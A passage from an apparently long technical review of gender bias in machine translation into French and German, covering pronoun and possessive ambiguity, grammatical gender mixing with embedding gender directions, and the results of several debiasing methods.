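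Neutral French doesn't always need new forms. *GeNRe* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) replaces generic masculines with collective nouns, such as "les soldats" ("the soldiers") with "l'armée" ("the army"). This works for groups but not for the individuals in WinoMT. A change of tense can also remove a gender mark. For "I felt really good", one of the systems that Savoldi and colleagues tested produced "Je me sentais vraiment bien", which is the same for speakers of any gender. The reference translation had the masculine "Je me suis senti". Their annotators accepted the neutral version, but the automatic score couldn't count it because it checks only for the masculine or feminine form.

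## How pronouns and possessives carry gender in each language

The pronoun rule, one of the two debiasing variants in the 2022 experiment, labels each sentence feminine or masculine according to its pronouns. This is simple in English, where "he" and "she" nearly always refer to people. French and German pronouns are less reliable for this purpose because the same form often has several meanings.

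The forms in bold can also translate a different English word in the table.

| English | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| he | **il** | **er** |
| she | **elle** | **sie** |
| it (subject) | **il**, **elle** | **er**, **sie**, es |
| they (several people or things) | ils, elles | **sie** |
| they (one person) | no settled form, sometimes iel | no settled form |
| his | **son**, **sa**, **ses** | **sein** |
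| her ("her work") | **son**, **sa**, **ses** | **ihr** |
| its | **son**, **sa**, **ses** | **sein**, **ihr** |
| their (several owners) | leur, leurs | **ihr** |
| her ("I saw her") | **la**, **l'**, **lui**, **elle** | **sie**, **ihr** |

German possessives also take endings, as in "seine" or "ihren". The table leaves out neuter nouns for people, such as "das Mädchen", which can go with "es" and "sein".

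German "sie" has the most meanings: "she", "they", "it" and, when capitalized, the polite "you". The verb often helps, because "sie ist" is singular and "sie sind" is plural. But a singular verb doesn't show whether "sie" refers to a woman or a grammatically feminine object such as a shovel, and "Sie sind" at the start of a sentence can mean "they are" or "you are".

The German possessive "ihr" can mean "her" or "their", and sometimes only common sense can settle which. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016) gives the example "Marie fand fünf verlassene Kätzchen im Keller" ("Marie found five abandoned kittens in the cellar"). If the next sentence is "Ihre Mutter war gestorben" ("… mother was dead"), the mother is probably the kittens'. If it is "Ihre Mutter war unzufrieden" ("… mother was displeased"), she is probably Marie's.

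### Whose gender a possessive shows

French possessives agree in gender with the noun they modify, not with the owner. "Her work" and "his work" are both "son travail", because "travail" is masculine, and "her car" and "his car" are both "sa voiture", because "voiture" is feminine. French also uses "son" before a feminine noun that starts with a vowel, as in "son idée" ("his idea" or "her idea"), so "son" doesn't reliably show the noun's gender either.

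Davis uses this to write French sentences that are hard to translate into English. In "L'homme leva la fille sur ses épaules" ("The man lifted the girl onto … shoulders"), "ses" must mean "his". If the man lifts her onto "son lit superposé" ("… bunk bed"), "son" more likely means "her".

German possessives show the gender of both the owner and the thing owned. The stem depends on the owner ("sein" for a man, "ihr" for a woman) and the ending on the thing owned, so "his dog" is "sein Hund" and "his work" is "seine Arbeit". Mewes and colleagues used only feminine nouns for the things owned in their German test, so that all the possessives would have the same ending.

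German can mark a person's gender where French can't. "The analyst finished her work" is "Die Analystin beendete ihre Arbeit" in German, where "die", "Analystin" and "ihre" all show that the analyst is a woman. No word in the French "L'analyste a terminé son travail" shows her gender.

### When a pronoun label goes wrong

The rule's labels are 1 for feminine, −1 for masculine and 0 for both, but it is unclear whether Fleisig and Fellbaum took them from the English sentence or from the translation.

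The table shows what would happen if the pronouns in the translation were counted. It assumes that the count includes German "sein" and "ihr" but excludes French "son" and "sa", which don't show the owner's gender.

| English | Translation | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director said she was tired. | La directrice a dit qu'**elle** était fatiguée. | 1 | right |
| His car broke down because it was old. | Sa voiture est tombée en panne parce qu'**elle** était vieille. | 1 | wrong, the owner is a man |
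| The director finished her work. | La directrice a terminé son travail. | none | missing |
| The director finished her work. | Die Direktorin beendete **ihre** Arbeit. | 1 | right |
| The nurse washed his hands because they were dirty. | Der Pfleger wusch sich die Hände, weil **sie** schmutzig waren. | 1 | wrong, "sie" is the hands |
| The nurse washed his hands. | Der Pfleger wusch sich die Hände. | none | missing |

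If the rule also treated "son" as masculine and "sa" as feminine, the third sentence would get −1 although the director is a woman.

The rule would also label French phrases such as "il y a" ("there is") and "il faut" ("it is necessary") masculine, even though "il" refers to nothing in them. German often uses the neuter "es" in such phrases, which the rule would ignore. This is the most direct way the neuter could have affected the 2022 results, but only if the rule counted pronouns in the translation. German would have had other errors, from "sie" meaning "they" and "Sie" meaning "you". Nobody has published a count of how often each kind of error occurs in the training text.

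Most of these errors disappear if the rule counts English pronouns. All six sentences in the table then get the right label, because their pronouns ("she", "his" and "her") all refer to people. A sentence also gets the same label whether the system translates it into French or German, so the shared forms couldn't explain why the pronoun rule worked better in German.

Some weaknesses would remain. The label covers the whole sentence, so it doesn't identify which person the pronoun refers to. A sentence with both "he" and "she" gets 0, and a sentence with only "they" gets no label.

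It seems more likely that Fleisig and Fellbaum counted English pronouns, since they already had a way to find them when they masked the gendered pronouns in the English training sentences. The French translation scores also show no sign of bad labels. If the adversary had learned to predict the grammatical gender of the French words for things like cars and doors, the translation model would have had to remove information it needs to choose the correct French articles. But the French system with the pronoun rule had the highest BLEU score of the three.

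### Why "it" needs the gender of a noun

To translate "it" into French or German, a system has to work out which noun the pronoun stands for and use that noun's grammatical gender. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The French word for suitcase, "la valise", is feminine, so the pronoun should be "elle". "Il" would refer to the trophy ("le trophée"), and the sentence would no longer make sense.

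The pronoun's gender also depends on how the system translated the noun. "River" can be "la rivière" or "le fleuve" in French, and a later pronoun has to match whichever word the system used.

Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models*, tested how well translation systems do this. Their measure, consistency, is the percentage of translations in which the pronoun has the same gender as the noun it should refer to. They used three sets of English sentences:

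- **Wino-X** has sentences like the one about the trophy, where the two candidate nouns differ in gender in the target language.
- **WinoMT** has its usual sentences about people in occupations.
- **BUG** has 1,717 sentences about people from real texts.

For nouns that refer to people, consistency is a less strict test than gender accuracy. If a system refers to a female developer as "le développeur" and then as "il", the translation is consistent but wrong.

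The table gives the range of scores across the systems tested, which included Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several open models. The last column shows results from a separate experiment with one small model, Opus-MT. It was trained further on sentences with gendered pronouns, with markers around each pronoun and the noun it referred to.

| Language | Has a neuter | Wino-X consistency | WinoMT consistency | Opus-MT gender accuracy, before and after |
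|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | yes | 31.4–41.3 | 68.2–78.0 | 66.0 → 76.8 |
| French | no | 35.3–56.6 | 63.2–73.3 | 56.5 → 60.1 |
| Russian | yes | 40.7–44.9 | 49.8–57.9 | 50.2 → 53.2 |
| Spanish | no | not tested | 55.1–75.2 | 60.4 → 67.9 |
| Hebrew | no | not tested | 56.5–69.3 | 56.6 → 63.5 |
| Arabic | no | not tested | 59.8–69.5 | 59.8 → 55.6 |

The systems did badly on "it". Most of the Wino-X scores are below the roughly 50% expected from picking one of the two nouns at random, because the systems often avoided the choice. About 68% of Opus-MT's German translations had a neutral pronoun such as "es", although only 22% of the nouns were neuter. In French, 31% had a form such as "cela" ("that") or "c'était" ("it was"). Systems translating into German can therefore wrongly fall back on the neuter for things, but this has little to do with how they translate people.

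For people, every system was more consistent in German than in French on WinoMT, and the reverse was true on BUG. The BUG scores are weaker evidence, because many of its sentences have no second noun of another gender to cause confusion. The WinoMT scores aren't exactly comparable either, because Yehudai and colleagues left out sentences whose translated pronoun doesn't show the person's gender. In French these include sentences with "son" or "sa", so the French and German scores come from partly different sentences.

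The last column of the table shows that accuracy rose by 10.8 points in German but only 3.6 in French. The same gap appeared in the 2022 experiment with a different method and model, so it probably isn't just a quirk of adversarial debiasing. However, the gains don't track whether a language has a neuter gender. Russian has a neuter and gained only 3.0 points, while Spanish has none and gained 7.5.

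The scoring seems accurate enough for these comparisons. Native speakers checked 150 cases in each language and agreed with the program on 144 in French and 148 in German. In German, the program can, for example, confuse the two meanings of "sein" (his, its) or "ihr" (her, their).

Larger language models are much better at matching "it" to a noun. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) tested 12 of them on pairs of English sentences, such as one that mentions a river followed by "It feels great to finally see it". The models were given a French translation of the first sentence and had to choose between two translations of the second, one with "la" and one with "le".

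GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, chose the correct one of two finished translations in 97% of cases when prompted to reason step by step, and in 88% to 92% without that instruction. NLLB-200, a conventional translation model, scored 64%. The older GPT-4 did worse with the reasoning prompt, scoring 88% compared with 94% for a simple prompt. Choosing between two translations is easier than writing one.

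*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) uses similar tests for the two languages, ContraPro for German and LCPT for French. Both give a model several versions of a translation that differ in one word, and the model passes if it assigns the highest probability to the correct version. This method avoids the problems of word alignment, but it doesn't show what the model would write on its own.

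### Translating "they"

French has masculine and feminine forms of the plural "they", while German uses "sie" for both. In "Two men knocked on two women's door, but they did not answer", "they" refers to the women, so the French pronoun must be "elles". If the sentence ends "but they did not get an answer", "they" refers to the men, so it must be "ils".

Davis found in July 2016 that Google, Bing and Yandex all translated "The girls sang a song and they danced" with the masculine "ils", although "they" could only mean the girls. Such errors would lower a French score but couldn't occur in German, which uses "sie" for any group. They hardly affect WinoMT scores, because WinoMT tests the gender of one person at a time.

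Singular "they" is difficult to translate into either language. German "sie" suggests several people when its verb is plural and a woman when its verb is singular. In French, "ils" and "elles" are plural, and the singular "il" and "elle" specify a gender.

Jourdan and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B translated singular "they" as a plural pronoun over 80% of the time when "they" came long after the person's occupation, and about half the time when it was close. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B almost always used a plural, as did the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, when given a plain request. When the prompt explained French inclusive forms, Llama 3.3 70B switched to "il" or "elle" in the shorter texts, and when the prompt also asked it to avoid bias, it used "iel" more often. So part of the difficulty is in understanding the English, before French grammar is involved.

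### Iel and the German alternatives

French has one fairly well-known neutral pronoun, "iel", which the dictionary Le Robert has added. Other forms, such as "al" and "ul", also exist. German has several proposed neutral pronouns, but no official body recognises any of them. Some German speakers use "xier", "en" or "dey", and others prefer no pronoun.

Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023), in *What about em?*, asked people affected by the issue how they would translate "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy". The German speakers used four different solutions:

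- They repeated the name ("also war Liam glücklich").
- They left out the pronoun ("und war deshalb froh").
- They used a general noun ("deshalb war die Person glücklich").
- They used a newer pronoun ("deswegen freut dey sich").

A rule that labels gender by counting German pronouns would give a misleading result for a translation that uses "Person". The noun is grammatically feminine, so a later pronoun would be "sie", and the sentence would get a feminine label whatever the person's gender. The same would happen in French with "la personne" and "elle".

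Lauscher and colleagues tested how Google Translate, Bing and DeepL handled English pronouns in translations into French, German, Danish, Italian and Farsi. They put eight sets of pronouns, including "he", "she", "they", "xe" and "ey", into the same sentences, and native speakers judged the translations.

The systems translated "they" about as often as "he" or "she", but they copied "xe" and "ey" unchanged into the translation 58% of the time. When they did translate one of these newer pronouns, they used a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. Some translations made no sense. In German, "Olivia found eir ring" became "Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring", as if "Eir" were a type of ring. Even with "they", one system made a guard of unknown gender male by writing "ihm" ("to him").

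Language models can now repeat some newer German pronouns. In a 2026 test, Mewes and colleagues introduced a person with a pronoun and then checked whether the model chose the same pronoun again, often after sentences about someone else. On average, the models were right 66.5% of the time with "er", 63.2% with "sie" and 66.7% with "xier", but only 23.5% with "en". When no pronoun had been introduced, they almost never chose a newer one, even after a gender-neutral noun.

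The similar scores for "er" and "sie" differ from earlier results in English, where models did better with "he" than with "she". Mewes and colleagues suggest that German nouns help because they mark the person's gender, which the pronoun also marks. This repetition could also make a German translation model easier to debias, but Mewes and colleagues didn't test translation.

### The experiment with artificial neutral endings

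In 2020, Saunders and colleagues used neutral placeholders to test whether a translation system could learn a new gender. They used placeholders for articles and noun endings in both German and Spanish, but not for the Spanish possessive, because "su" already means "his", "her" and "their".

The systems were trained on small sets of simple sentences, most of which had a tag after the noun to show the person's gender, and then tested on WinoMT sentences with "they". The table shows how often the systems used the neutral form for the right person. The spill-over columns show the percentage-point increase in how often they also used it for the other person in the sentence. Lower is better, because the tag was meant for only one person.

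| Training sentences | German accuracy | Spanish accuracy | German spill-over | Spanish spill-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 2.7 | 4.2 | – | – |
| "The trainer finished their work", no tag | 13.5 | 6.4 | 28.8 | 3.9 |
| The same sentence with a tag | 27.3 | 25.4 | 28.2 | 25.1 |
| Tag, with "the work" instead of "their work" | 23.0 | 32.1 | 39.6 | 27.5 |
| Two tagged people who "finished the work" | 20.2 | 38.8 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
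| Two tagged nouns and nothing else | 19.4 | 56.5 | 4.4 | 0.7 |

Without tags, accuracy rose by 10.8 points in German and 2.2 in Spanish. Saunders and colleagues think the possessive may be the reason. In German, "their work" had its own form, so the training sentences showed the neutral gender on both the noun and the possessive, whereas the Spanish "su trabajo" was the same for every gender. Results in French would probably be closer to those in Spanish, since "son travail" doesn't show the owner's gender either.

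The best tagged training set also differed by language. German did best with the sentences that kept "their", while Spanish did best with the bare list of nouns, which was the worst tagged set for German. Saunders and colleagues again suggest that losing the possessive hurt German. The better method in the 2022 result also depended on the language, but the likely cause here is a difference in possessives, not the neuter.

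Possessives could have played a similar role in the 2022 experiment, though probably a smaller one. German text uses "ihre" for "her" and "seine" for "his", which encourages a model to distinguish them, while French text often uses "son" for both. But the model would have had to learn any such link before the fine-tuning, which masked the English pronouns.

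## How grammatical gender mixes with a model's gender direction

A gender direction should show how strongly a model associates a word with men or women. In French and German, it can also reflect the grammatical gender of ordinary nouns such as "table", so a debiasing method that removes the direction may damage grammatical agreement. Several studies have found this mixing in word vectors. But the mixing is a weak explanation for the 2022 result, because Fleisig and Fellbaum calculated their direction from English words.

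### Computing and removing a direction

A model represents a word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" leaves a difference that is partly gender and partly noise, since the two words also differ in how often and where people use them. The usual method therefore takes the differences for ten such pairs of words and finds their main direction (their first principal component), which should mainly reflect what the pairs have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues published this method in 2016, and Fleisig and Fellbaum also used it.

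If d is a vector of length 1 in that direction and w is the vector of some word, the projection of w is a single number:

w · d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

A positive number means that the word leans towards "he", and a negative one that it leans towards "she". To remove the lean, the method subtracts that part of the vector:

w′ = w − (w · d)d

The projection of w′ is exactly 0.

*How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) projects English nouns onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and reports 0.06 for "manager" and −0.10 for "nurse". Neither noun has a grammatical gender in English, so the opposite signs must come from how people write about managers and nurses.

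The same calculation in Italian gives 0.073 for "secolo" ("century") and −0.079 for "zuppa" ("soup"). People don't associate centuries with men, but "secolo" is masculine and "zuppa" is feminine. Models build word vectors from neighbouring words, and grammatical agreement changes those neighbours. In French, "table" often appears near "la", "longue" and "elle", which also appear near words for women. In a language with grammatical gender, a projection alone therefore can't show whether a noun is closer to "she" because of a stereotype or because of grammar.

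### The size of the effect in German

McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, compared the two influences in German, Spanish, Dutch and English. They trained word vectors on subtitles of the same 5,700 documents in each language, and repeated the training ten times. They then used an association test, which starts with a score for each word:

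s(w) = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

The test statistic is the sum of these scores for one set of words minus the sum for another. One test compared career words with family words to look for a stereotype. The other compared masculine nouns with feminine ones. Its nouns for objects, such as "sun" and "moon", had opposite genders in German and Spanish. If the meaning of "sun" caused the association, the word would raise the statistic in one language and lower it in the other.

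| Language and comparison | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, career and family | 0.61 | 1.6 | below 0.01 |
| Dutch, career and family | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| German, career and family | 1.53 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| German, masculine and feminine nouns | 2.62 | 1.9 | below 0.01 |
| Spanish, masculine and feminine nouns | 2.38 | 1.9 | below 0.001 |

The effect size divides the difference between the two sets by the spread of the scores, and its maximum is 2. It is better than the test statistic for comparing languages. German has a larger career–family statistic than English, but its effect size is only about half that of English. The career–family result was not statistically significant in German or Spanish. The grammatical effect in German has an effect size close to 2.

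Grammar also distorted the career–family test. The statistic was −0.03 among German masculine nouns, so the stereotype disappeared, but 0.80 among feminine nouns. A researcher who chose different German nouns for the same topics could therefore reach a different conclusion about bias.

McCurdy and Serbetçi then reduced every word in the training text to its dictionary form and trained new vectors. This removed the gendered forms of articles and adjectives. In Dutch and English, they also replaced gendered pronouns with the word for "he". The association between masculine nouns and men fell below 0.2 in every language, and the career–family association also weakened in English and German. The grammatical effect evidently came from the forms of the surrounding words. A translation system can't remove those forms from its output, because it has to write them.

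Both noun sets were masculine or feminine, so the experiment doesn't show where neuter nouns would fall.

Removing the gender direction after training is much less effective than changing the training text. Gonen and colleagues compared pairs of Italian nouns for objects and found that nouns of the same gender were more similar, on average, than nouns of different genders. The difference in average similarity was 0.057, compared with 0.009 for the English translations of the same pairs. After they removed the gender direction, every noun's projection onto it was 0, but the difference was still 0.049 because most of the grammatical gender information was elsewhere in the vectors.

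German also showed a gap (0.076, against 0.043 in English). Changing all neighbouring words to their masculine forms worked well in Italian, but in German it left "eine" unchanged because the morphological analyser listed a rare masculine reading for it. As a result, "eine" continued to mark nouns as feminine. Changing the neighbouring words to their dictionary forms worked better in German.

### Separating the two kinds of gender in French

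If a model's gender direction mixes grammar with meaning, one solution is to measure the grammatical part and subtract it. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) did this for French and Spanish in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*.

Zhou and colleagues calculated a first direction, d_PCA, from the differences between paired words such as "man" and "woman". For the grammatical direction, d_g, they collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. Most of these nouns have no partner of the other gender, so they instead used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups. It predicted the gender of new nouns with an accuracy of 0.83 in French and 0.92 in Spanish. The French direction is therefore a rougher measure of grammatical gender than the Spanish one, and subtracting it probably leaves more grammatical gender behind.

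The cosine similarity of the two directions was 0.389, where 0 would mean no overlap and 1 would mean that they were identical. Some overlap is unavoidable, since the word for "woman" is feminine in both senses. The semantic direction, d_s, is what remains after subtracting the overlap:

d_s = d_PCA − ⟨d_PCA, d_g⟩ d_g

The angle brackets stand for the same multiplication as the dot above, so with vectors of length 1 the formula subtracts 0.389 times d_g.

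Suppose "table" has a grammatical value of −1 (feminine) and a semantic value of 0. The uncorrected direction has a grammatical component of 0.389 and a semantic component of 0.921, so the projection of "table" onto it is −0.389. Removing this projection changes the grammatical value to −0.849 and the semantic value to 0.358. The noun has lost 15% of its grammatical gender and now leans towards men, although it had no semantic lean before. With the corrected direction, the projection is 0, so "table" doesn't change.

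Zhou and colleagues used the corrected direction to remove the semantic lean from object nouns. They treated occupations with two forms differently, because "directrice" ("female director") should lean towards women. They moved the two forms until both were equally far from the neutral point. Their bias score measures how unequal the associations of the two forms are:

| Measure | French, before | French, after | Spanish, before | Spanish, after |
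|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias score | 2.34 | 0.24 | 3.69 | 0.31 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings | 0.729 | 0.722 | 0.739 | 0.736 |

Zhou and colleagues' best method also debiased English vectors and aligned the French or Spanish vectors with them. The bias score fell by about 90% in both French and Spanish, and the vectors remained almost as good at matching human judgments of which words are similar. The French and Spanish scores aren't comparable, since the Spanish list had 58 occupations and the French one only 23. Zhou and colleagues left out nouns with only one form, such as "médecin".

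The improvement was smaller on a second test, which was closer to translation. The vectors had to rank the feminine French occupation first, given an English occupation and a feminine French adjective. A perfect score is 1. The score for feminine forms rose from 0.17 to 0.31 and the score for masculine forms fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.64, so about two thirds of the gap between them remained.

### Newer models and whole sentences

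The vectors in these experiments are fixed, so "table" has the same vector in every sentence. Newer language models give each word a contextual vector, which depends on the rest of the sentence. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) looked for a grammatical gender direction in contextual vectors, again in French and Spanish.

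They placed nearly 6,000 object nouns per language in ten neutral sentence templates, and also took sentences from Wikipedia. They compared three ways of finding the direction. The simplest, subtracting the average vector of the feminine nouns from that of the masculine nouns, worked best overall. Across all settings, removing the direction found this way eliminated 93% of the gender gap between object nouns, compared with 44% for the method Zhou and colleagues had used.

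Xiao and Li also measured how much of the gap between forms such as "directeur" and "directrice" survived. They wanted to keep it, because the two forms refer to different people. With the template sentences and the simplest method, the results were:

| Language | Gap between object nouns removed | Gap between occupation forms kept |
|---|---|---|
| French (three models) | 97–99% | 76–78% |
| Spanish (three models) | 96–98% | 78–92% |

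Removing even a direction calculated only from objects therefore reduces the difference between a male and a female director, by nearly a quarter in French. Some of that loss is harmless, since "directrice" is also grammatically feminine. Xiao and Li did not test translation, so their experiment can't show how much of the lost difference a translation system would need.

Their description of the scores is also inconsistent. They say in one place that they measure the remaining gap along the grammatical direction, where it would always be 0 after removal, and in another that they use a semantic direction. Only the second description fits the published figures.

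### Why one direction may not be enough for German

Zhou and colleagues expected that their approach could extend to German, but they left languages with more than two gender classes for future work. Xiao and Li did not test one either. The mathematics is not the main obstacle, because discriminant analysis can separate three groups with two directions instead of one, and the formula would then subtract both.

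German grammatical gender may be harder to find in a model. In *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Schröter and Basirat (2025) measured how much a noun's vector in multilingual BERT, a 2018 model trained on 104 languages, reduces a simple classifier's uncertainty about the noun's gender. The vectors were more informative for Arabic, Danish and Italian, which have two genders, than for German, Greek and Russian, which have three. Schröter and Basirat point out that the three-gender languages also have less regular grammar, and that the amount of training text may matter. They did not include French.

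German articles cause a further problem because they combine gender with case, so "der" has both masculine and feminine uses. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) tested whether models distinguish these uses. They calculated a small change to a model's weights to shift it from "der" to "die" for subjects, and trained the change not to affect any other combination of gender and case.

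Changing a German version of BERT to make "die" more likely in some sentences also made it slightly more likely where "der" was the correct feminine form. The shifts were usually below one percentage point because Drechsel and colleagues only allowed changes that left the model's general performance almost intact. They also compared the 1,000 weights that mattered most for each change. Changes between the same two articles shared 75% to 90% of these weights on average across different combinations of gender and case, compared with 39% for a control group with different articles.

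These models seem to store German gender partly as associations with particular words. Pushing "der" away from masculine could then disturb feminine phrases too. French has less of this problem, since "le" and "la" don't change with case. The largest of the six models, with about 3 billion parameters, showed less spillover, so the effect may be weaker in the much larger models people use now.

### Gender in models that share several languages

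A multilingual model could use one gender direction for all its languages or a separate one for each. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) found that gender representation in multilingual BERT is partly shared across languages and partly separate. The researchers used short biographies in English, French and Spanish, and trained classifiers to predict each person's gender from the model's vectors. A classifier trained on English was right for 96.0% of the French biographies, nearly as many as one trained on French (97.5%).

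They then removed gender step by step. They trained a classifier to predict gender, deleted the direction it used, and repeated this 100 times, each time on what was left. The table shows how well a new classifier could predict gender and profession afterwards.

| Biographies | Gender, before | Gender, after removal learned in the same language | Profession, before | Profession, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
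| English | 99.3 | 53.7 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| French | 97.8 | 71.4 | 73.0 | 68.2 |
| Spanish | 85.7 | 72.5 | 57.8 | 51.8 |

A classifier that always chose the more common gender would get the same low gender figures. But when Gonen and colleagues removed the English gender directions from French, gender accuracy fell only to 95.1%. The first few directions were similar in the two languages, with a cosine similarity of 0.777 for the first pair, but the many weaker ones were not. Removing one shared direction therefore leaves plenty of French gender information in place.

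Removal also reduced accuracy on professions more in French (4.8 points) and Spanish (6.0) than in English (1.8). One would expect this if gender and occupation are harder to separate in languages whose occupation nouns have a gender. But the French and Spanish biography collections were also much smaller and over 70% male, which could explain part of the difference. Gonen and colleagues had too few German biographies to test.

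Larger models also share representations of gender across languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined Llama 3 and Aya 23, two 2024 models with 8 billion parameters each, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They split the models' internal activity into features, which are directions that each respond to one recognisable property. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 tested languages that mark gender.

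They also forced a single gender feature to an unusually high or low value while the models translated. This could change the gender in English, French and German translations, but it sometimes failed or produced nonsense, and the right strength depended on the language. Features for masculine gender overlapped by 40.6% with those for singular number, probably because words such as French "il" express both. Intervening on gender could therefore affect number too, although side effects were rare in their tests.

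Brinkmann and colleagues warn that sharing one representation of a grammatical category between two languages may cause bias when the languages use that category differently. For example, a gender direction that the model learned mainly from English would fit "she" well but "la table" badly.

### Consequences for debiasing

Removing a mixed direction can delete information that a translation needs for agreement. This risk should be lowest in English, where few words agree in gender. It should be higher in French because more words agree, but French has only two gender classes, which are easier to measure and subtract. German marks gender on fewer words than French, but its three classes and shared article forms make it harder to find a direction that affects only words for people.

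*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* comes closest to testing this directly. It removed gender from the word vectors of systems translating into German, Hebrew and Russian. Debiasing every word piece garbled the translations, so the later tests debiased only profession words.

| Method | Applied to the English input | Applied to the translation model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a gender direction from word pairs | 49.6 | 48.0 |
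| Removing directions one after another | 43.2 | 50.7 |
| Removing all gender that a linear classifier can find | 43.4 | 53.8 |

The two more thorough methods lowered accuracy when applied to the English side and raised it when applied to the target-language side, where mixing with grammatical gender should have done the most harm. Removing a single gender direction made little difference on either side. So removing gender from a language that marks it on nouns doesn't always damage the grammar, though the garbled translations suggest that it can. The experiment did not include French.

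No study has yet shown that mixed directions caused the difference between French and German in the 2022 experiment. Fleisig and Fellbaum used the same English word pairs for both languages, and they trained the model to make a sentence's position on the gender direction hard to guess rather than deleting the direction. French and German nouns could directly affect that position only if it was computed from the translation rather than the English sentence.

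The translation quality scores don't fit the explanation well either. If the gender direction did worse in German because it had removed German grammar, the damage to agreement should have lowered BLEU. But the gender direction raised BLEU in German and lowered it only in French, where this variant did best on gender bias. BLEU is a crude measure of agreement, though, because it counts all words equally.

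## How other debiasing methods fare by language

Accuracy improved more in German than in French in the 2022 experiment, but other debiasing methods don't consistently work better in German. One method improved French much more, and another improved both languages about equally. Results also vary among languages with a neuter gender. Training data and the availability of feminine job titles explain the differences at least as well as the neuter does.

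### Fine-tuning on 388 sentences

In 2020, Saunders and Byrne removed much of the masculine default from three translation systems by training each for a few minutes on a small set of extra sentences. They wrote two English sentences for each of 194 occupations, on the pattern "The [occupation] finished [his/her] work", then translated them by machine and corrected the translations by hand.

| | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
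|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs in the original training data | 17.5 million | 10 million | 185,000 |
| Accuracy before | 60.1 | 49.6 | 51.3 |
| Accuracy after the 388 sentences | 78.3 | 68.6 | 65.7 |
| The same, without WinoMT's occupations | 71.2 | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| Accuracy after much longer training on the 388 sentences | 85.3 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

German ended with the highest accuracy mainly because it started highest. It gained 18.2 points, compared with 19.0 for Spanish and 14.4 for Hebrew.

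Part of the gain came from learning the words for the tested occupations. When Saunders and Byrne replaced the sentences about those occupations with others, such as "The tall woman finished her work", all three systems improved less. The Hebrew system's gain shrank the most, probably because it had learned fewer job titles from its small training set.

The extra training also made general translation worse. After the longer training, the German BLEU score fell from 42.7 to 36.5. To limit the damage, Saunders and Byrne tried adding a penalty to the loss:

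new loss = translation loss + λ × Σ F × (new weight − old weight)²

The sum runs over all the weights in the model. F estimates how much the original translations depend on each weight, so the penalty mostly protects the weights that matter for general translation, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With the penalty, BLEU fell by only about half a point in each language. Accuracy was 74.2% in German, 67.8% in Spanish and 65.2% in Hebrew, so the penalty reduced the improvement by about 4 points in German and by less than 1 point in the other two languages.

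### Gender-swapped training data

A much larger set of automatically produced sentences helped less. Saunders and Byrne swapped the gendered English words in the training sentences, for example "he" for "she" and "man" for "woman". They translated the swapped sentences with the original system, then trained it further on the old and new sentences together.

Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 64.0% in German and from 49.6% to 52.8% in Spanish, but fell from 51.3% to 48.3% in Hebrew. Training on the old sentences alone gave 60.7% in German, 53.0% in Spanish and 53.6% in Hebrew. The swapping itself therefore raised accuracy by about 3 points in German, made almost no difference in Spanish and lowered it by about 5 points in Hebrew.

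A weakness of this method is that a biased system writes the new translations. If the English now mentions a female doctor but the system still writes "der Arzt", the new sentence pair trains the model to make the error it was meant to correct. The Hebrew system was probably the least reliable of the three, which may be why the swapping did harm in Hebrew.

### Rescoring finished translations

Rescoring changes the gender of words in a finished translation and leaves everything else alone. It has three steps:

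1. The original system translates the sentence and writes, for example, "der Arzt" for a female doctor.
2. A program lists versions of the translation with other gender forms, such as "die Ärztin".
3. A debiased system chooses the most probable version.

The general BLEU scores fell by at most 0.3 points, since the debiased system can't change the rest of the sentence. The method also works on commercial systems, because it needs only their output. Saunders and Byrne applied it to the translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected in 2019:

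| System | German accuracy | Spanish accuracy | Hebrew accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Translator | 74.1 → 82.0 | 47.3 → 65.8 | 48.1 → 63.9 |
| Google Translate | 59.4 → 80.0 | 53.1 → 68.9 | 53.7 → 64.6 |
| Amazon Translate | 62.4 → 81.8 | 59.4 → 71.1 | 50.5 → 62.8 |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6 → 78.4 | 45.6 → 66.0 | 46.6 → 62.5 |

In German, the systems were 25.5 points apart before rescoring and 3.6 points apart afterwards. The final score depended much more on the language and its rescoring tools than on the original system. Gains in German ranged from 7.9 points for Microsoft to 29.8 for SYSTRAN. A difference in gains between two languages is therefore weak evidence about their grammar if the systems started with different amounts of bias.

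German scored highest after rescoring and is the only one of the three languages with a neuter gender. But it also had the most training data, so it is impossible to tell from these three languages whether the neuter or the amount of data explains its higher scores.

### Labelling the gender of each word

Stafanovičs and colleagues tested five languages, two with neuter nouns and three without. Their method labels English words with the gender of their translations:

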